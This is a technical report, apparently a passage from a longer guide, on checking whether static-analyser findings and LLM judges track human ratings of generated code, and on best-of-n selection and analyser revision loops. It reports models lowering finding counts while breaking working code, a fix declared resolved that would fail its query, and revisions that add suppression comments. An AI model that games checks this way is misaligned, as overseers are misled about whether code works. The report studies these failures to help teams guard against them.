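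CoReEval, a benchmark that Ouédraogo and colleagues published in 2025, compares language models' readability scores with human ratings. According to Kadam, the models' scores correlated with the ratings at 0.25 in Java and 0.02 in Python. An older static model, which computes readability from features of the text, reached 0.31 in Java. The static model therefore accounts for about 10% of the variation in the human ratings in Java (the square of its correlation), while the language models account for about 6% in Java and practically none in Python.

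Correlations can also be low because the raters often disagree with each other. No score can match two people who rate the same snippet differently. A correlation with human ratings is therefore hard to interpret unless the study also reports how well the raters agreed.

### Kadam's 440 ratings

Kadam's review found that only 17% of 628 studies on improving generated code used any human evaluation. For techniques that return findings to the model, the share was 9%. The paper's new experiments include human ratings, which agree with the analyser far better than the results above would suggest.

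Kadam rated 440 programs for readability and maintainability on a scale from 1 to 5, using a rubric with a written description for each level. The sample included 110 programs from each of four models, spread across techniques and benchmarks, and Kadam drew it before looking at any automated score. A second rater, an engineer who is not an author of the paper, rated 383 of the same programs. Three more engineers rated 114 of them. None of the raters could see which model or technique had produced a program, or its automated scores.

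The table compares the ratings with each other, with SonarQube's count of maintainability findings, and with scores from an LLM judge (Claude Opus 5.5), which Kadam controlled for length.

| Comparison | Programs | Weighted kappa | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadam and the number of findings | 440 | – | −0.81 |
| Kadam and the LLM judge | 440 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Kadam and the second rater | 383 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
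| Mean of those two raters and the LLM judge | 383 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Three further engineers and the mean of the first two raters | 114 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Three further engineers and the LLM judge | 114 | – | 0.67 |

Weighted kappa measures whether two raters give the same scores, while a Spearman correlation measures only whether they put the programs in the same order. In the quadratic version that Kadam uses, a disagreement of two points counts four times as much as a disagreement of one:

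$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared difference between the two raters' scores}}{\text{average squared difference if their scores were paired at random}}$$

Suppose one rater gives five programs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a harsher one gives them 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The average squared difference is 0.8, and it would be 4.0 if the scores were paired at random, so kappa is 1 − 0.8/4.0 = 0.80. The Spearman correlation is about 0.97, because both raters put the programs in almost the same order. A kappa of 0.63 is moderate agreement, as Kadam describes it.

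Kadam concludes that the automated measures track human judgement and not only the analyser's own rules. The figures partly support this, but in this table Kadam agrees more closely with SonarQube than with the colleague who read the same programs, which is a reason to examine the −0.81 more closely.

### What could explain a correlation of −0.81

One possible explanation is that the rater, Kadam, also designed the study and chose the analysers, and probably knows their rules better than most developers do. Someone with that knowledge can notice an unused variable or a deeply nested loop without seeing the analysers' reports.

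The agreement between the two raters suggests how large this effect might be. If both ratings reflect a shared judgement plus individual errors of similar size, then a rater's correlation with any measure unrelated to those errors can be at most the square root of the correlation between the raters. The square root of 0.66 is 0.81, so Kadam's correlation with the findings is at this limit. To reach it under these assumptions, a simple count of findings would have to capture the raters' shared judgement perfectly, which is hard to believe. More likely, Kadam rates more consistently than the second rater, or dislikes some things the analyser flags that the second rater doesn't mind.

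There is another clue in the judge's scores. If the two raters' scores have a similar spread, the mean of their ratings can correlate with the judge at 0.72 only if the second rater alone correlates with it at about 0.52:

$$\frac{0.79 + 0.52}{\sqrt{2 + 2 \times 0.66}} \approx 0.72$$

The figure is approximate because these are rank correlations and the two raters did not rate exactly the same set. It is well below Kadam's 0.79. However, the three additional engineers reached 0.67, so people other than the author can agree with the judge fairly well.

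Kadam does not report the correlation between the second rater's scores and the findings. That correlation would be about −0.53 (−0.81 × 0.66) if the second rater's scores are related to the findings only through what they share with Kadam's scores, but the published figures are consistent with anything from about −0.1 to almost −1. A correlation of −0.53 would still be stronger than CoReEval's 0.31, so the choice of rater probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

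The written rubric is a second candidate, and *PrismaCoder* (2026) isolates its effect in an experiment. Twenty people rated 100 samples of Python and HTML code, some with a single overall score and some with a rubric, and three LLM judges did the same. For Claude Sonnet 5, Kendall's tau with the human ratings rose from 0.29 without the rubric to 0.67 with it. Tau is calculated from pairs of programs and is usually lower than an ordinary correlation. For normally distributed scores, these values correspond to correlations of about 0.44 and 0.87.

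The rubric alone therefore made about as much difference as the gap between the weaker studies and Kadam's. But the rise shows only that readers with the same checklist give similar answers, which doesn't mean the checklist describes what makes code easy to maintain. An analyser's rules are also a checklist, so raters whose rubric mentions nesting, naming and unused code will agree better with an analyser that checks the same things. Kadam's raters all used the rubric, so the study has no ratings made without it for comparison.

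Length is easier to test. Kadam correlated the ratings with the number of findings in each program, not the density, and longer programs tend to have more findings. If raters also dislike long programs, the ratings and the number of findings will be correlated even if the findings themselves don't affect the ratings. By the formula for partial correlations, length could explain all of the −0.81 only if the product of its correlations with the ratings and with the number of findings were −0.81, for example if they were −0.9 and 0.9.

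Suppose length correlates at −0.7 with the ratings and +0.7 with the findings, which would both be high. The partial correlation is then

$$\frac{-0.81 + 0.7 \times 0.7}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.49)(1 - 0.49)}} = \frac{-0.32}{0.51} \approx -0.63$$

Kadam's ratings also agreed closely with a judge's length-adjusted scores, which would be unlikely if the ratings mainly penalised long programs. Length may well inflate the correlation, but it is very unlikely to account for most of it.

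The last explanation is the range of quality in the sample. A correlation shrinks when programs hardly differ, as in the C# study where nearly all of them passed. Kadam's sample includes strong and weak models, several benchmarks, and programs that failed their tests. If the relation is linear with an even scatter, and k is the spread of findings in a narrower sample as a fraction of the original spread, the correlation r becomes

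$$r' = \frac{k\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + k^2 r^2}}$$

Halving the spread would reduce the correlation from 0.81 to 0.57, and only a sample with less than a quarter of the original spread would reduce it to 0.31. Differences between techniques are unlikely to be the source of that spread, because the raters gave no higher scores to code that a model had revised to satisfy the analyser, although it had far fewer findings. Differences between benchmarks are a more likely source, since a short script and a long solution to a contest problem would differ in both findings and ratings, whichever model wrote them.

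The published figures come close to ruling out only one of the four explanations, that the correlation is mainly due to length. Two simple calculations on Kadam's ratings would settle much of the rest: the second rater's correlation with the findings, and the correlation within each benchmark or, better still, within each task. A grader choosing between two answers to the same request needs to know whether people prefer the one with fewer findings, which a high correlation across 440 unrelated programs doesn't show.

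The results support using findings to compare large sets of programs that differ widely in quality. They give much weaker support for ranking two working programs that differ by three findings. All the raters work at Cerby, which employs Kadam and funded the study, so they may share habits that other teams don't have.

### Which complaints an analyser could detect

A correlation also doesn't show what people object to. According to *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026), classic studies of code review found that about 75% of comments concern maintainability, such as readability, naming and structure, and the rest concern functional defects. Code smells and coding rules also concern maintainability, but many of the comments require knowledge that an analyser doesn't have.

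*Trace2Eval* (2026) gives examples of the reasons people wrote down for preferring one coding agent's output to another's. They include the clarity of the solution and its logic, with a frequency of 12.3%, and redundant or missing explanations, with a frequency of 3.1%. An analyser can detect that a function has no description, but it can't determine whether a description is redundant or whether the logic is clear to someone who knows what the program is for.

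The next table sorts typical complaints by what a checker would need to know.

| Complaint | What a checker needs | Can an analyser detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent formatting | The text of the file | Yes |
| Too many parameters, or a very long function | The code and an agreed limit | Yes |
| Duplicated code | The whole project | Yes, if it has the project and the copies are similar enough |
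| A method that belongs in another class | The links between classes and the purpose of each | Partly, by counting the links |
| A misleading name | What the code is meant to do | Rarely |
| Failure to use an existing helper function | What the helper is for | Only if someone writes a rule for that helper |
| A breach of an unwritten convention | The team's habits | No |
| A solution to the wrong problem | The request | No, this needs tests or a reader |

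Claude Opus 4.8 used a helper function for only the first line of a warning, which is an example of the sixth complaint. The maintainers could have written a rule against printing directly to the error stream, but a default rule set wouldn't contain one. METR's maintainers also rejected working patches over standards that aren't in any configuration file.

AI reviewers have more context than an analyser but still run into this problem. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 54% of surveyed developers reported AI reviews missing important issues at least half the time. Developers attributed the AI's incorrect comments to missing, undocumented knowledge of the project (32%) and to code or documentation outside the change under review (28%). The survey also found that 55% gave their AI reviewer instructions specific to the project or team,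 which is the same remedy as writing custom analyser rules.

Analysers also flag code that people accept. In the human-written Python that Improta and colleagues analysed, a single Pylint rule, *protected-access*, produced 202,259 findings, about 47% of all findings about interfaces between parts of the code. The rule flags code that uses another object's members when their names begin with an underscore, which by convention marks them as internal. All of this code was in published projects, so somebody presumably accepted it. Two functions written by the same team may use each other's internals for good reasons. A grader who counts every such finding as a fault is applying a stricter standard than the projects' developers did.

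A team can measure this gap by sorting, say, 200 of its past review comments on quality into those the current rules would have raised, those a new rule could raise, and those that need a person. If the groups have 30, 50 and 120 comments, the analyser covers 15% of what reviewers object to, and custom rules could bring that to 40%. The other 60% would still need a person, whatever thresholds the team chose.

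Reviewers' comments are a better source of human judgement than their approvals. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* cites studies in which 64.7% of pull requests received no comments and 18% got little more than a remark that the change looked good. A reviewer may leave no comments because the code is fine or because they didn't read it closely.

### LLM judges as a third yardstick

An LLM judge can assess things that no analyser rule covers, such as whether a name fits its purpose, and it costs far less than a human reviewer. Its scores are better used as a third measure alongside analyser findings and human ratings than as a replacement for either.

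Kadam lists several known biases in judges. The order of two answers can affect the verdict, and judges tend to prefer longer answers and answers from their own model. Mittal and colleagues (2026) found that judges prefer longer explanations of code, while developers prefer shorter ones. Moon and colleagues (2026) renamed variables and added comments, which doesn't change what a program does. Every judge they tested changed its scores, even when told to write tests before judging.

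Good names help readers, so a judge of readability can be right to respond to them. It is at fault if it reacts to any change, useful or not. A comment that merely repeats the next line should not raise a program's score, but an LLM judge can reward one, as Radon's comment term does.

Kadam guarded against some of these biases by adjusting the scores for length and adding GPT-6.1 Sol, a model from another company, as a second judge. The two judges' scores correlated at 0.72, and GPT-6.1 Sol's correlated with the human ratings at 0.74. The judges' rankings of the thirteen models correlated at 0.79. Kadam points out that neighbouring models can still swap places at that level of agreement, and doesn't rank one model above another when the two judges disagree on their order.

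Agreement between judges is not evidence that they agree with people. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) describes a procedure that splits a rubric into small criteria, finds the ones on which five judges disagree most, and has a model rewrite them, without using any human ratings. After the rewriting, the judges agreed more with each other but no more with people. The judges weren't grading code, but a team that tunes a code-quality rubric until two judges agree is doing much the same thing.

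In Kadam's study, the judge and FrontierCode's own LLM grader correlated at 0.86 on that benchmark, higher than any agreement between a judge and a person. The tasks and rubrics were different, so this could mean that FrontierCode's criteria are easier to apply consistently, or that language models share preferences.

The choice of rubric affects a patch's score more than the random variation between repeated judgements. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) compared three rubrics for each task, all written by the same model from the same instructions. The rubrics averaged 10.42, 10.47 and 10.44 criteria and gave almost identical weights to each kind of quality. When a judge scored the same patch five times with one rubric, the standard deviation averaged 0.020. Between the three rubrics, it was 0.081, about four times as large.

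Averaging a judge's scores over many runs removes the variation between runs, but the choice of rubric is a larger source of error. If a grader generates a new rubric for each evaluation, a model's score on a task could change even if its code hasn't. Keeping the same rubric makes scores comparable over time, but only human ratings can show whether that rubric is good.

### A procedure for validating a score

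Before relying on a quality score, a team can test it on the kind of code the team works with. This takes two or three developers a few days.

1. Draw a stratified sample of programs that passed their tests, with several answers to each task. Cover every model, a range of lengths, and programs with no findings, a few and many. Draw it before looking at the results the score is supposed to support.
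2. Write a rubric that describes each level in terms of what a maintainer would experience, such as having to read a function twice to see what it returns. Leave out anything that just restates an analyser rule.
3. Have at least two people rate a small pilot set, discuss their disagreements and clarify the rubric. Then fix the wording and discard the pilot ratings.
4. Have the raters work separately on the main sample, in random order, without seeing the model's name, the findings or each other's scores.
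5. Report how well the raters agree, then compare their average rating with each automated score among answers to the same task, controlling for length.

The sample in the first step has a larger share of extreme programs than the team's normal output, which will inflate the correlation. Weighting each program by the number of similar programs it represents corrects for this. With 100 programs, a correlation of 0.5 has a 95% interval from about 0.34 to 0.63, and with 400 it runs from 0.42 to 0.57. Several answers to one task provide less information than the same number of unrelated programs, so the true intervals are somewhat wider. A bootstrap that resamples whole tasks accounts for this.

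The team should also check the rubric for items that favour one measure. *NoeVera* (2026), which describes a system for planning experiments, reports removing six rubric items that gave credit for using a tool instead of for using the evidence correctly. The equivalent here would be an item that rewards short functions in a rubric meant to test a score based on function length.

The order of the third step matters if the team also wants an LLM judge. *Trace2Eval* first refined the criteria until the human annotators agreed more closely, then fixed those ratings as the reference, and only then adjusted the automated judge to match them. Adjusting both together would let the reference drift towards whatever the judge can assess easily. The team should keep some of the human ratings out of the adjustment and use them to test the finished judge.

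Raters should preferably maintain similar code and have had no part in designing the grader. Hiding the model's name may not be enough. Kadam notes that raters could recognise a technique by its style, such as comments that set out a plan. Running one formatter on every program and removing comments that silence an analyser will hide some of these signs. If the team wants to know whether comments help, it can't remove them all.

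If the raters hardly agree, the team should improve the rubric before drawing any conclusion about the automated scores. Averaging ratings from more people also helps. When any two raters' ratings correlate at 0.66, the mean of three raters' ratings has a reliability of 3 × 0.66 / (1 + 2 × 0.66), or about 0.85. By the square-root rule, the highest correlation an automated score could be expected to reach rises from 0.81 to 0.92.

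A regression handles the comparison in the last step. For answer i to task t, it estimates

$$\text{rating}_{ti} = a_t + b \ln(\text{length}_{ti}) + c \times \text{findings}_{ti} + \text{error}_{ti}$$

The term a_t gives each task its own starting level, so a hard task doesn't count against the models that attempted it. The coefficient c is the change in rating associated with one more finding, for programs of equal length on the same task. *NoeVera* used a similar model to adjust its system's scores to a common length of 1,240 words. The adjustment moved scores by less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 and did not change any ranking, so length did not explain the result.

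Simple correlations can give a first estimate of how much findings add to length in predicting ratings. Suppose that, within tasks, ratings correlate at −0.55 with findings and −0.50 with length, and that findings and length correlate at 0.60. Length alone explains 25% of the variation in ratings, and length and findings together explain about 35%, so findings add about 10 percentage points. A team that saw only the −0.55 correlation would conclude that findings explain 30% of the variation, without knowing that a line count could explain most of that.

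The team should also check whether an LLM judge could replace a human rater. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a benchmark for AI code reviewers, does this with the Alt-Test, which Calderon and colleagues published in 2025. The test requires at least three human raters. It leaves out each rater in turn and measures whether the judge or that rater comes closer to the remaining raters' answers. The judge passes if it does at least as well as the human rater in half or more of these comparisons, within a margin agreed in advance to allow for its lower cost. For a few programs, the team should also rename variables, add useless comments and swap the order of answers. It should reject a judge whose scores then change by more than the differences it is supposed to detect.

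The team can also use these ratings to improve the rule set. For each common rule, they can compare programs that break it with programs of similar length that don't, and drop the rule from the quality score if the raters show no preference. The rule may still be worth keeping as a warning about bugs or security problems, because people often miss those when reading a short program.

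## Using findings to select or revise code

A team can use findings to choose among several programs or to prompt a model to revise one. Both methods work by lowering the number of findings, so the team cannot conclude from a lower number that the code has become safer, more correct or easier to read.

### Best-of-n with a test filter

Best-of-n takes four steps.

1. Ask the model for n programs for the same task, with enough randomness that they differ.
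2. Run the available tests and discard every program that fails one.
3. Run the analysers on the rest and add up the weights of each program's findings.
4. Return the program with the lowest total. If no program passed, report a failure instead of returning the tidiest one.

The tests come first because failing a sound test proves that a program is wrong, which a finding rarely does. *Pareto Optimal Code Generation* (2025) uses the same order and calls it "staged verification". A fast filter, such as compiling the code and running the first few tests, removes programs that cannot be right, and a trained model then ranks the rest. The method described here ranks the remaining programs with static analysers instead of a trained model.

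The ranking depends on the weights. Blyth, Licorish and colleagues (2025), in *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop*, give a security finding from Bandit 30, 20 or 10 points depending on its severity, and every Pylint finding 3 points. With those weights, four samples might compare like this:

| Sample | Passes the tests? | Security findings | Pylint findings | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
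| A | No | 0 | 0 | Discarded |
| B | Yes | 1 (medium) | 1 | 23 |
| C | Yes | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| D | Yes | 0 | 5 | 15 |

Sample C ranks first when the findings are weighted, although B would have ranked first on a simple count. Blyth and colleagues set the weights by expert consensus and call them preliminary. Oddly, the penalty for an undefined variable is no higher than for a missing description, so the unit tests have to catch undefined variables.

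Drawing more samples can also make the selected program more likely to be wrong. Suppose 1% of the programs that pass the available tests are wrong and have fewer findings than any correct program, perhaps because they leave out a difficult case. Ranking 16 passing programs by findings will select such a program whenever one is present, which raises the chance of choosing one from 1% with a single draw to about 15% (1 − 0.99¹⁶).

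Kadam found that choosing the best of 16 samples, instead of taking a single sample, lowered the share of HumanEval+ tasks that Gemma 4 31B solved from 96.06% to 90.88%. It raised the share for gpt-oss-120b, a weaker model, from 81.27% to 86.97%, probably because the test filter had more wrong programs to remove.

### The analyser loop

An analyser loop revises one program instead of choosing among several. Blyth and colleagues built theirs as follows.

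1. Run the tests, Bandit and Pylint on the current program.
2. Choose a few findings, favouring those with higher weights.
3. Insert each finding's description into the code at the line it concerns, with markers around that line.
4. Ask the model for the whole program with those problems fixed. If the program failed a test, include the error details.
5. Test and analyse the new version, and keep it if its fitness is at least as high as the current version's.
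6. Stop when there is nothing left to fix, or after ten rounds.

The fitness of a program S is

$$f(S) = \begin{cases} -\text{total weight of its findings} & \text{if it passes every test} \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A broken program can therefore never replace a working one, even if the broken one has cleaner code. The stopping rule in the published pseudocode needs correcting before use. It continues the loop only while fitness is above zero, which never happens, so the loop would not start.

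An example in the paper shows why the loop needs tests. GPT-4o had inserted a table name into a database query, much as the earlier `count_rows` function does, and the analyser reported a possible injection attack. The revised program passes the name separately:

```python
cursor.execute("SELECT COUNT(*) FROM ?", (table_name,))
```

A placeholder is the standard fix when the inserted text is a value, but SQLite does not accept one for a table name. The query fails, the function's exception handler prints a message, and the caller receives `None` instead of a count. Blyth and colleagues describe the finding as successfully resolved. The revision would have failed any test that counted the rows of a real table.

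They ran the loop with GPT-4o on PythonSecurityEval, a set of 470 tasks, 457 of which have tests. These are the results with two findings per round:

| Share of programs | Before | After up to ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as insecure | 45.05% | 13.41% |
| With Pylint convention findings | 85.93% | 18.24% |
| With Pylint warnings | 56.92% | 12.75% |
| With Pylint refactor findings | 16.70% | 2.20% |
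| With Pylint errors | 21.10% | 15.60% |
| Passing all tests | 36.7% | 46.59% |

Errors fell the least. One of the most common remaining findings was Pylint's failed-import error, which often occurs because a library is not installed on the machine running the analysis. Editing the program cannot fix that.

The rise of ten percentage points in the pass rate doesn't show that fixing findings makes code more correct. The pass rate could not fall on these tests, because the fitness rule prevents the loop from replacing a passing program with a failing one. The model also received error details from the same tests that later graded it, so the rise shows that GPT-4o can debug with test feedback.

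The fall in flagged programs has a similar weakness. Nearly two thirds of the programs failed their tests at the start, and more than half still did at the end. When both versions of a program fail, the loop keeps the one with the lower total weight, so a failing program can improve its score by having code removed. Reporting the share of passing programs that were flagged, before and after the loop, would remove this doubt.

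Revision also introduced a new security finding in about 5% of rounds, and the fitness rule can accept such a revision. If a new version removes four Pylint findings (12 points) and adds one low-severity security finding (10 points), its fitness rises by 2. A stricter rule would reject any revision that adds a security finding.

### Revisions without a test gate

In *LintEval*, Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model breaks working code with no safeguard in place. They collected 13,061 C++, Python and Java programs that already passed their tests, and asked each model once to remove the analyser's findings. Each task has 50 to 200 test cases, so the tests are more likely than HumanEval's to detect a subtle change.

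| | Programs that still passed | Net findings removed, programs that passed | Net findings removed, programs that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68.3% | 90.4% | 89.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 67.1% | 87.8% | 86.8% |

Both models broke almost a third of the programs while revising them. The analyser's findings were nearly the same whether the revised program worked or not, so a grader who saw only the findings would have had no warning that a program was broken.

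The size of the edits may explain some of the damage. GPT-5.4-mini added or deleted an average of 60 lines per passing program, and the programs in the benchmark average 61 lines. Replacing a line counts as one deletion and one addition, so the model rewrote up to half of a typical program, mostly to fix style issues. Conventional automatic fixers broke fewer programs (23.7%) but removed only 25.9% of the findings in those that still passed.

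A test gate would replace each broken revision with the original program. If findings were spread evenly, GPT-5.4-mini would then remove about 0.683 × 90.4%, or 62%, of all findings without failing any of these tests. The gate would exclude almost a third of the apparent improvement because that share came from programs that no longer worked.

### Why the number of calls must be equal

Blyth and colleagues compared programs before and after up to ten rounds of revision, so the revised programs had taken far more calls to the model. Some of the improvement might have come from repeated attempts alone, even without findings in the prompt.

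A technique that uses several model calls should have to beat best-of-n with the same number of calls and the same analysers, not just a single call. Suppose a model writes a clean, correct program 20% of the time, and a technique that uses four calls raises this to 50%. Four independent attempts would include at least one such program 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, of the time. If the tests and analysers recognised that program, best-of-n could select it, and the technique would be worse than asking four times.

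Kadam made this comparison with budgets of 1, 4, 8 and 16 calls. The four main models were Claude Opus 5.5, gpt-oss-120b and two versions of Gemma 4, the 31B and the 26B-A4B. Besides best-of-n and an analyser loop, Kadam tested five techniques:

- an instruction to write good code
- a plan written before the code
- self-refinement, in which the model criticises its own program and revises it
- a second instance of the model that acts as a reviewer
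- retrieval, which adds passages from style guides and examples of secure code to the prompt

Kadam also fine-tuned the two Gemma models. Every call, including a reviewer's, counted towards the budget. Techniques that need only one call used the remaining calls to draw more samples, which the same ranker then compared.

Kadam's analyser loop, which resembles the one by Blyth and colleagues, returns up to three findings per round, with security findings first. It keeps a revision if the revision has fewer findings and passes the public tests, which are the examples given in the prompt. Neither the loop nor the best-of-n ranker had access to the hidden tests that measured correctness.

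Whether self-refinement appears to help depends on the baseline. With four calls, it left 0.92 to 4.08 fewer maintainability findings per 1,000 lines than a single call, depending on the model, but 4.16 to 5.36 more than best-of-n, also using four calls.

Kadam also compared 66 published techniques with best-of-n on Gemma 4 31B. Each technique ran in its published configuration, and best-of-n used about four calls. Each comparison used the main measure of the quality the technique was meant to improve. Only one technique beat best-of-n by more than the 95% margin of error, and 22 were worse by more than that margin. About two of the 66 would be expected to win by chance.

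### Asking for good code in a single call

With only one call, there is nothing to rank, so any difference comes from the prompt. The quality instruction raised the density of maintainability findings for all four models, by 3.99 to 7.11 per 1,000 lines. Planning first raised it by 1.23 to 7.95.

Longer programs explain part of the increase. With the instruction, programs were 9% to 14% longer and had 0.26 to 0.39 more findings each. At the same number of findings per line, the extra length would have raised the count by only 9% to 14%, but Claude Opus 5.5's count rose by roughly 40%, from 0.67 per program to more than 0.9. So either the added code had more findings per line, or the instruction also changed the rest of the program.

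Kadam did not break the increase down by rule. A model told to write robust code may well add exception handlers, helper functions and extra parameters, which all give an analyser more to flag. Some of these additions may improve the code, but the other measures show little evidence of improvement. Cognitive complexity did not change by more than the margin of error for any model. An LLM judge rated the code higher for two models, by at most 0.14 on a five-point scale, but a second judge did not confirm either increase.

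The tasks came from RACE and NoFunEval, whose prompts already include a quality requirement. The experiment therefore measured the effect of adding a general instruction to a specific one. An instruction might help more when the prompt has no quality requirement.

On Claude Opus 5.5, best-of-n reached a density of 15.32 without the instruction and 20.01 with it. A team that used the two together could easily miss this difference, because it would only see the density fall from 26.56 with one call to 20.01 with four.

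### Fewer findings but lower ratings

Among the techniques without fine-tuning, only the analyser loop clearly beat best-of-n on findings across all four models. The loop and best-of-n each had a budget of four calls. The next table shows the density of maintainability findings and the judge's scores.

| | Claude Opus 5.5 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 26B-A4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Findings per 1,000 lines, single call | 21.37 | 29.22 | 26.52 | 28.89 |
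| Findings per 1,000 lines, best-of-n | 15.32 | 21.82 | 19.23 | 20.65 |
| Findings per 1,000 lines, analyser loop | 7.81 | 11.31 | 10.19 | 10.80 |
| Judge's score (1–5), single call | 4.30 | 3.55 | 3.74 | 3.96 |
| Judge's score (1–5), best-of-n | 4.73 | 3.92 | 4.48 | 4.27 |
| Judge's score (1–5), analyser loop | 4.53 | 3.75 | 3.94 | 3.84 |

The loop left 7.51 to 10.51 fewer findings per 1,000 lines than best-of-n, but the judge rated the loop's code 0.17 to 0.54 points lower on every model. The second judge rated the loop's code lower on three of the four models. In the blind human ratings described earlier, the loop's programs scored 0.14 points below those from best-of-n, within the margin of 0.26.

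The judge still preferred the loop's code to a single call's on three of the four models, so the loop did not generally make code worse than the first draft, but it used its calls less effectively than best-of-n. On Claude Opus 5.5, for example, the loop removed twice as many findings per program as best-of-n but gained only about half as much on the judge's scale.

The programs in this test averaged only 31 to 45 lines, so the difference in findings per program is smaller than the densities suggest. Compared with best-of-n, the loop removed an extra 0.20 to 0.39 findings per program, or about one finding for every three to five programs. A reader could easily overlook one missing description or unused import among five programs.

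This can explain why the human ratings did not rise, but not why the judge's scores were lower. A plausible reason is that the loop keeps patching its first draft, while best-of-n can choose a program with a better design, though Kadam did not test this. The loop also stops when it has nothing left to fix. Kadam's iterative techniques used about 60% of their budget on average, so best-of-n had more calls.

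The loop also did better on the count of findings. However, SonarQube's count included reports from Pylint and Bandit, the same tools that guided the loop and the best-of-n ranking. Like Kadam's other maintainability figures, the count included failing programs.

The security results show a similar gap. Compared with best-of-n, the loop more than halved the share of programs with a security finding, for instance from 31.23% to 13.79% on Claude Opus 5.5. Kadam also used two benchmarks that run tests or attacks and count only programs that are both working and secure. The difference between the loop and best-of-n was within the margin of error on both benchmarks for all four models.

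The loop may still have a small benefit. On CWEval, one of these two benchmarks, it scored higher than best-of-n on 11 of the 13 models Kadam tested. Its average score across all 13 was about three points higher. The models all attempted the same 119 tasks, so these are not 13 independent results. On the other benchmark, BaxBench, the loop scored lower than best-of-n on three of the four main models. A team can expect the loop to produce code that passes its security analyser much more often but is only slightly more secure, if at all.

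Of the 66 published techniques, 29 target security. Code from 23 of these triggered fewer reports from a rule-based detector than code from best-of-n did, but only six techniques produced more code that was both working and secure.

### What happened to correctness

Compared with a single call, a budget of four calls for the loop lowered the share of HumanEval+ tasks solved by 6.17 points on Claude Opus 5.5, 9.94 on Gemma 4 31B and 5.05 on Gemma 4 26B-A4B, but raised it by 3.59 points on gpt-oss-120b. The next table shows the effect of larger budgets on three of the models. Kadam measured the findings on other tasks.

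| Budget for the loop | Opus 5.5: findings per 1,000 lines | Opus 5.5: HumanEval+ | Gemma 31B: findings per 1,000 lines | Gemma 31B: HumanEval+ | gpt-oss: findings per 1,000 lines | gpt-oss: HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 call | 21.37 | 96.40% | 26.52 | 96.06% | 29.22 | 81.27% |
| 4 calls | 7.81 | 90.23% | 10.19 | 86.12% | 11.31 | 84.86% |
| 8 calls | 6.90 | 91.39% | 8.48 | 85.00% | 10.56 | 85.03% |
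| 16 calls | 3.63 | 84.77% | 4.80 | 83.01% | 8.73 | 87.50% |

The losses occurred even though the loop kept only revisions that passed the public tests, so those tests must have missed some of the errors that the revisions introduced. But if the models saw the HumanEval+ problems in training, as Kadam suspects, the first draft may be a memorized answer, and any revision would move away from it. A model that starts at 96% also has far more correct programs to break than incorrect ones to repair.

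On programming contests held after every model's training cutoff, the loop changed scores by no more than the margin of error. Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 69.82% to 72.17%, and Gemma 4 31B from 27.68% to 28.48%. Kadam concludes that the large losses are specific to HumanEval+, since a ten-point loss would have shown up in the contest results.

That is true of ten percentage points, but the loop could still break the same proportion of correct programs as it did on HumanEval+, where Gemma 4 31B lost 9.94 of 96.06 points, or about 10% of what it had solved. Losing 10% of its correct contest programs would lower its score by less than three points, and the margin there is about six. LiveCodeBench problems published after Gemma's cutoff provide better evidence. Gemma 4 31B solved 69.91% of them with one call and 79.48% with the loop, so the loop does not break a tenth of this model's correct programs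 on every benchmark.

Results on whole-repository tasks give more reason for caution about the loop. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 such tasks written in 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 75.17% with one run to 66.24% with the loop, more than the margin of error. Planning, self-refinement and retrieval also clearly lowered this model's score, so the analyser is not the only possible cause. Across the 13 models, the loop solved fewer tasks than a single run on 11, by about 2.5 points on average, and fewer than best-of-n on all 13. Most of these differences are too small to trust individually, but together they suggest that the loop solves slightly fewer of the larger tasks.

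### Rules for using these methods

Before revising any code, a team should divide its tests into a gate set and a hidden set. The team uses the gate set to decide which revisions to keep, and the model may see error messages from those tests. The hidden set stays out of the revision loop. The team runs it on both the first draft and the final version of each program, then counts how many programs the revisions repaired and how many they broke. The team needs both counts because the net change can be zero even when many programs were repaired and many were broken.

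If the team then uses the hidden tests to choose between the two versions, those tests are no longer hidden, and the team needs new ones to report a pass rate. For an existing project, the team can use the full test suite as the gate and tests written for the new feature as the hidden set.

The gate should also reject a revision that adds a security finding or a suppression comment, unless a person approves it. Deletions need a check too, because analysers rarely flag the removal of a protective step. Kadam's review cites a study in which, for this reason, adding a static-analysis gate to repeated revision raised the rate of hidden security degradation from 12.5% to 20.8%.

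If a system uses Pylint and Bandit findings to select or revise code, security tests and blind ratings of a sample of programs are held-out measures of the result. A SonarQube count is not held out if it imports the Pylint and Bandit reports. Kadam cites a user study of CORE, a tool that revises code to satisfy an analyser, in which reviewers rejected 55.11% of the revisions that had passed CodeQL.

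Three rounds are a sensible limit. Blyth and colleagues found that many programs stopped improving by the third or fourth round. In Kadam's experiment, up to four calls, which allows three rounds, removed more than 60% of the maintainability findings on every model. Returning only one finding per round made progress slow in the Blyth study, and returning three to five worked best. The loop should stop sooner if only style findings remain, since an automatic formatter can fix many of those without another call.

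Best-of-n is the better default when the aim is code that people find easier to read. The loop makes sense when certain findings, such as hard-coded passwords, would block a merge anyway. A team could also combine the two by generating three programs, keeping the best, and using a fourth call to fix any serious findings left in it. Kadam did not test that combination, so the team should compare it with best-of-four on its own tasks.

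## Training a model with findings as part of the reward

Selecting or revising code requires extra model calls on every request. Training the model on the same signals should let it produce cleaner code in a single call, but any fault in the signals then affects everything the model writes. Researchers rarely check for such side effects. Of the 124 studies of training methods in Kadam's review, only 15 measured a quality other than the one they targeted.

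### Fine-tuning on clean programs

The simplest method is to have a model write several programs for each task, keep those that pass the tests and have no findings, and train the model to imitate them. Empty programs can't enter the training data, because they fail the tests.

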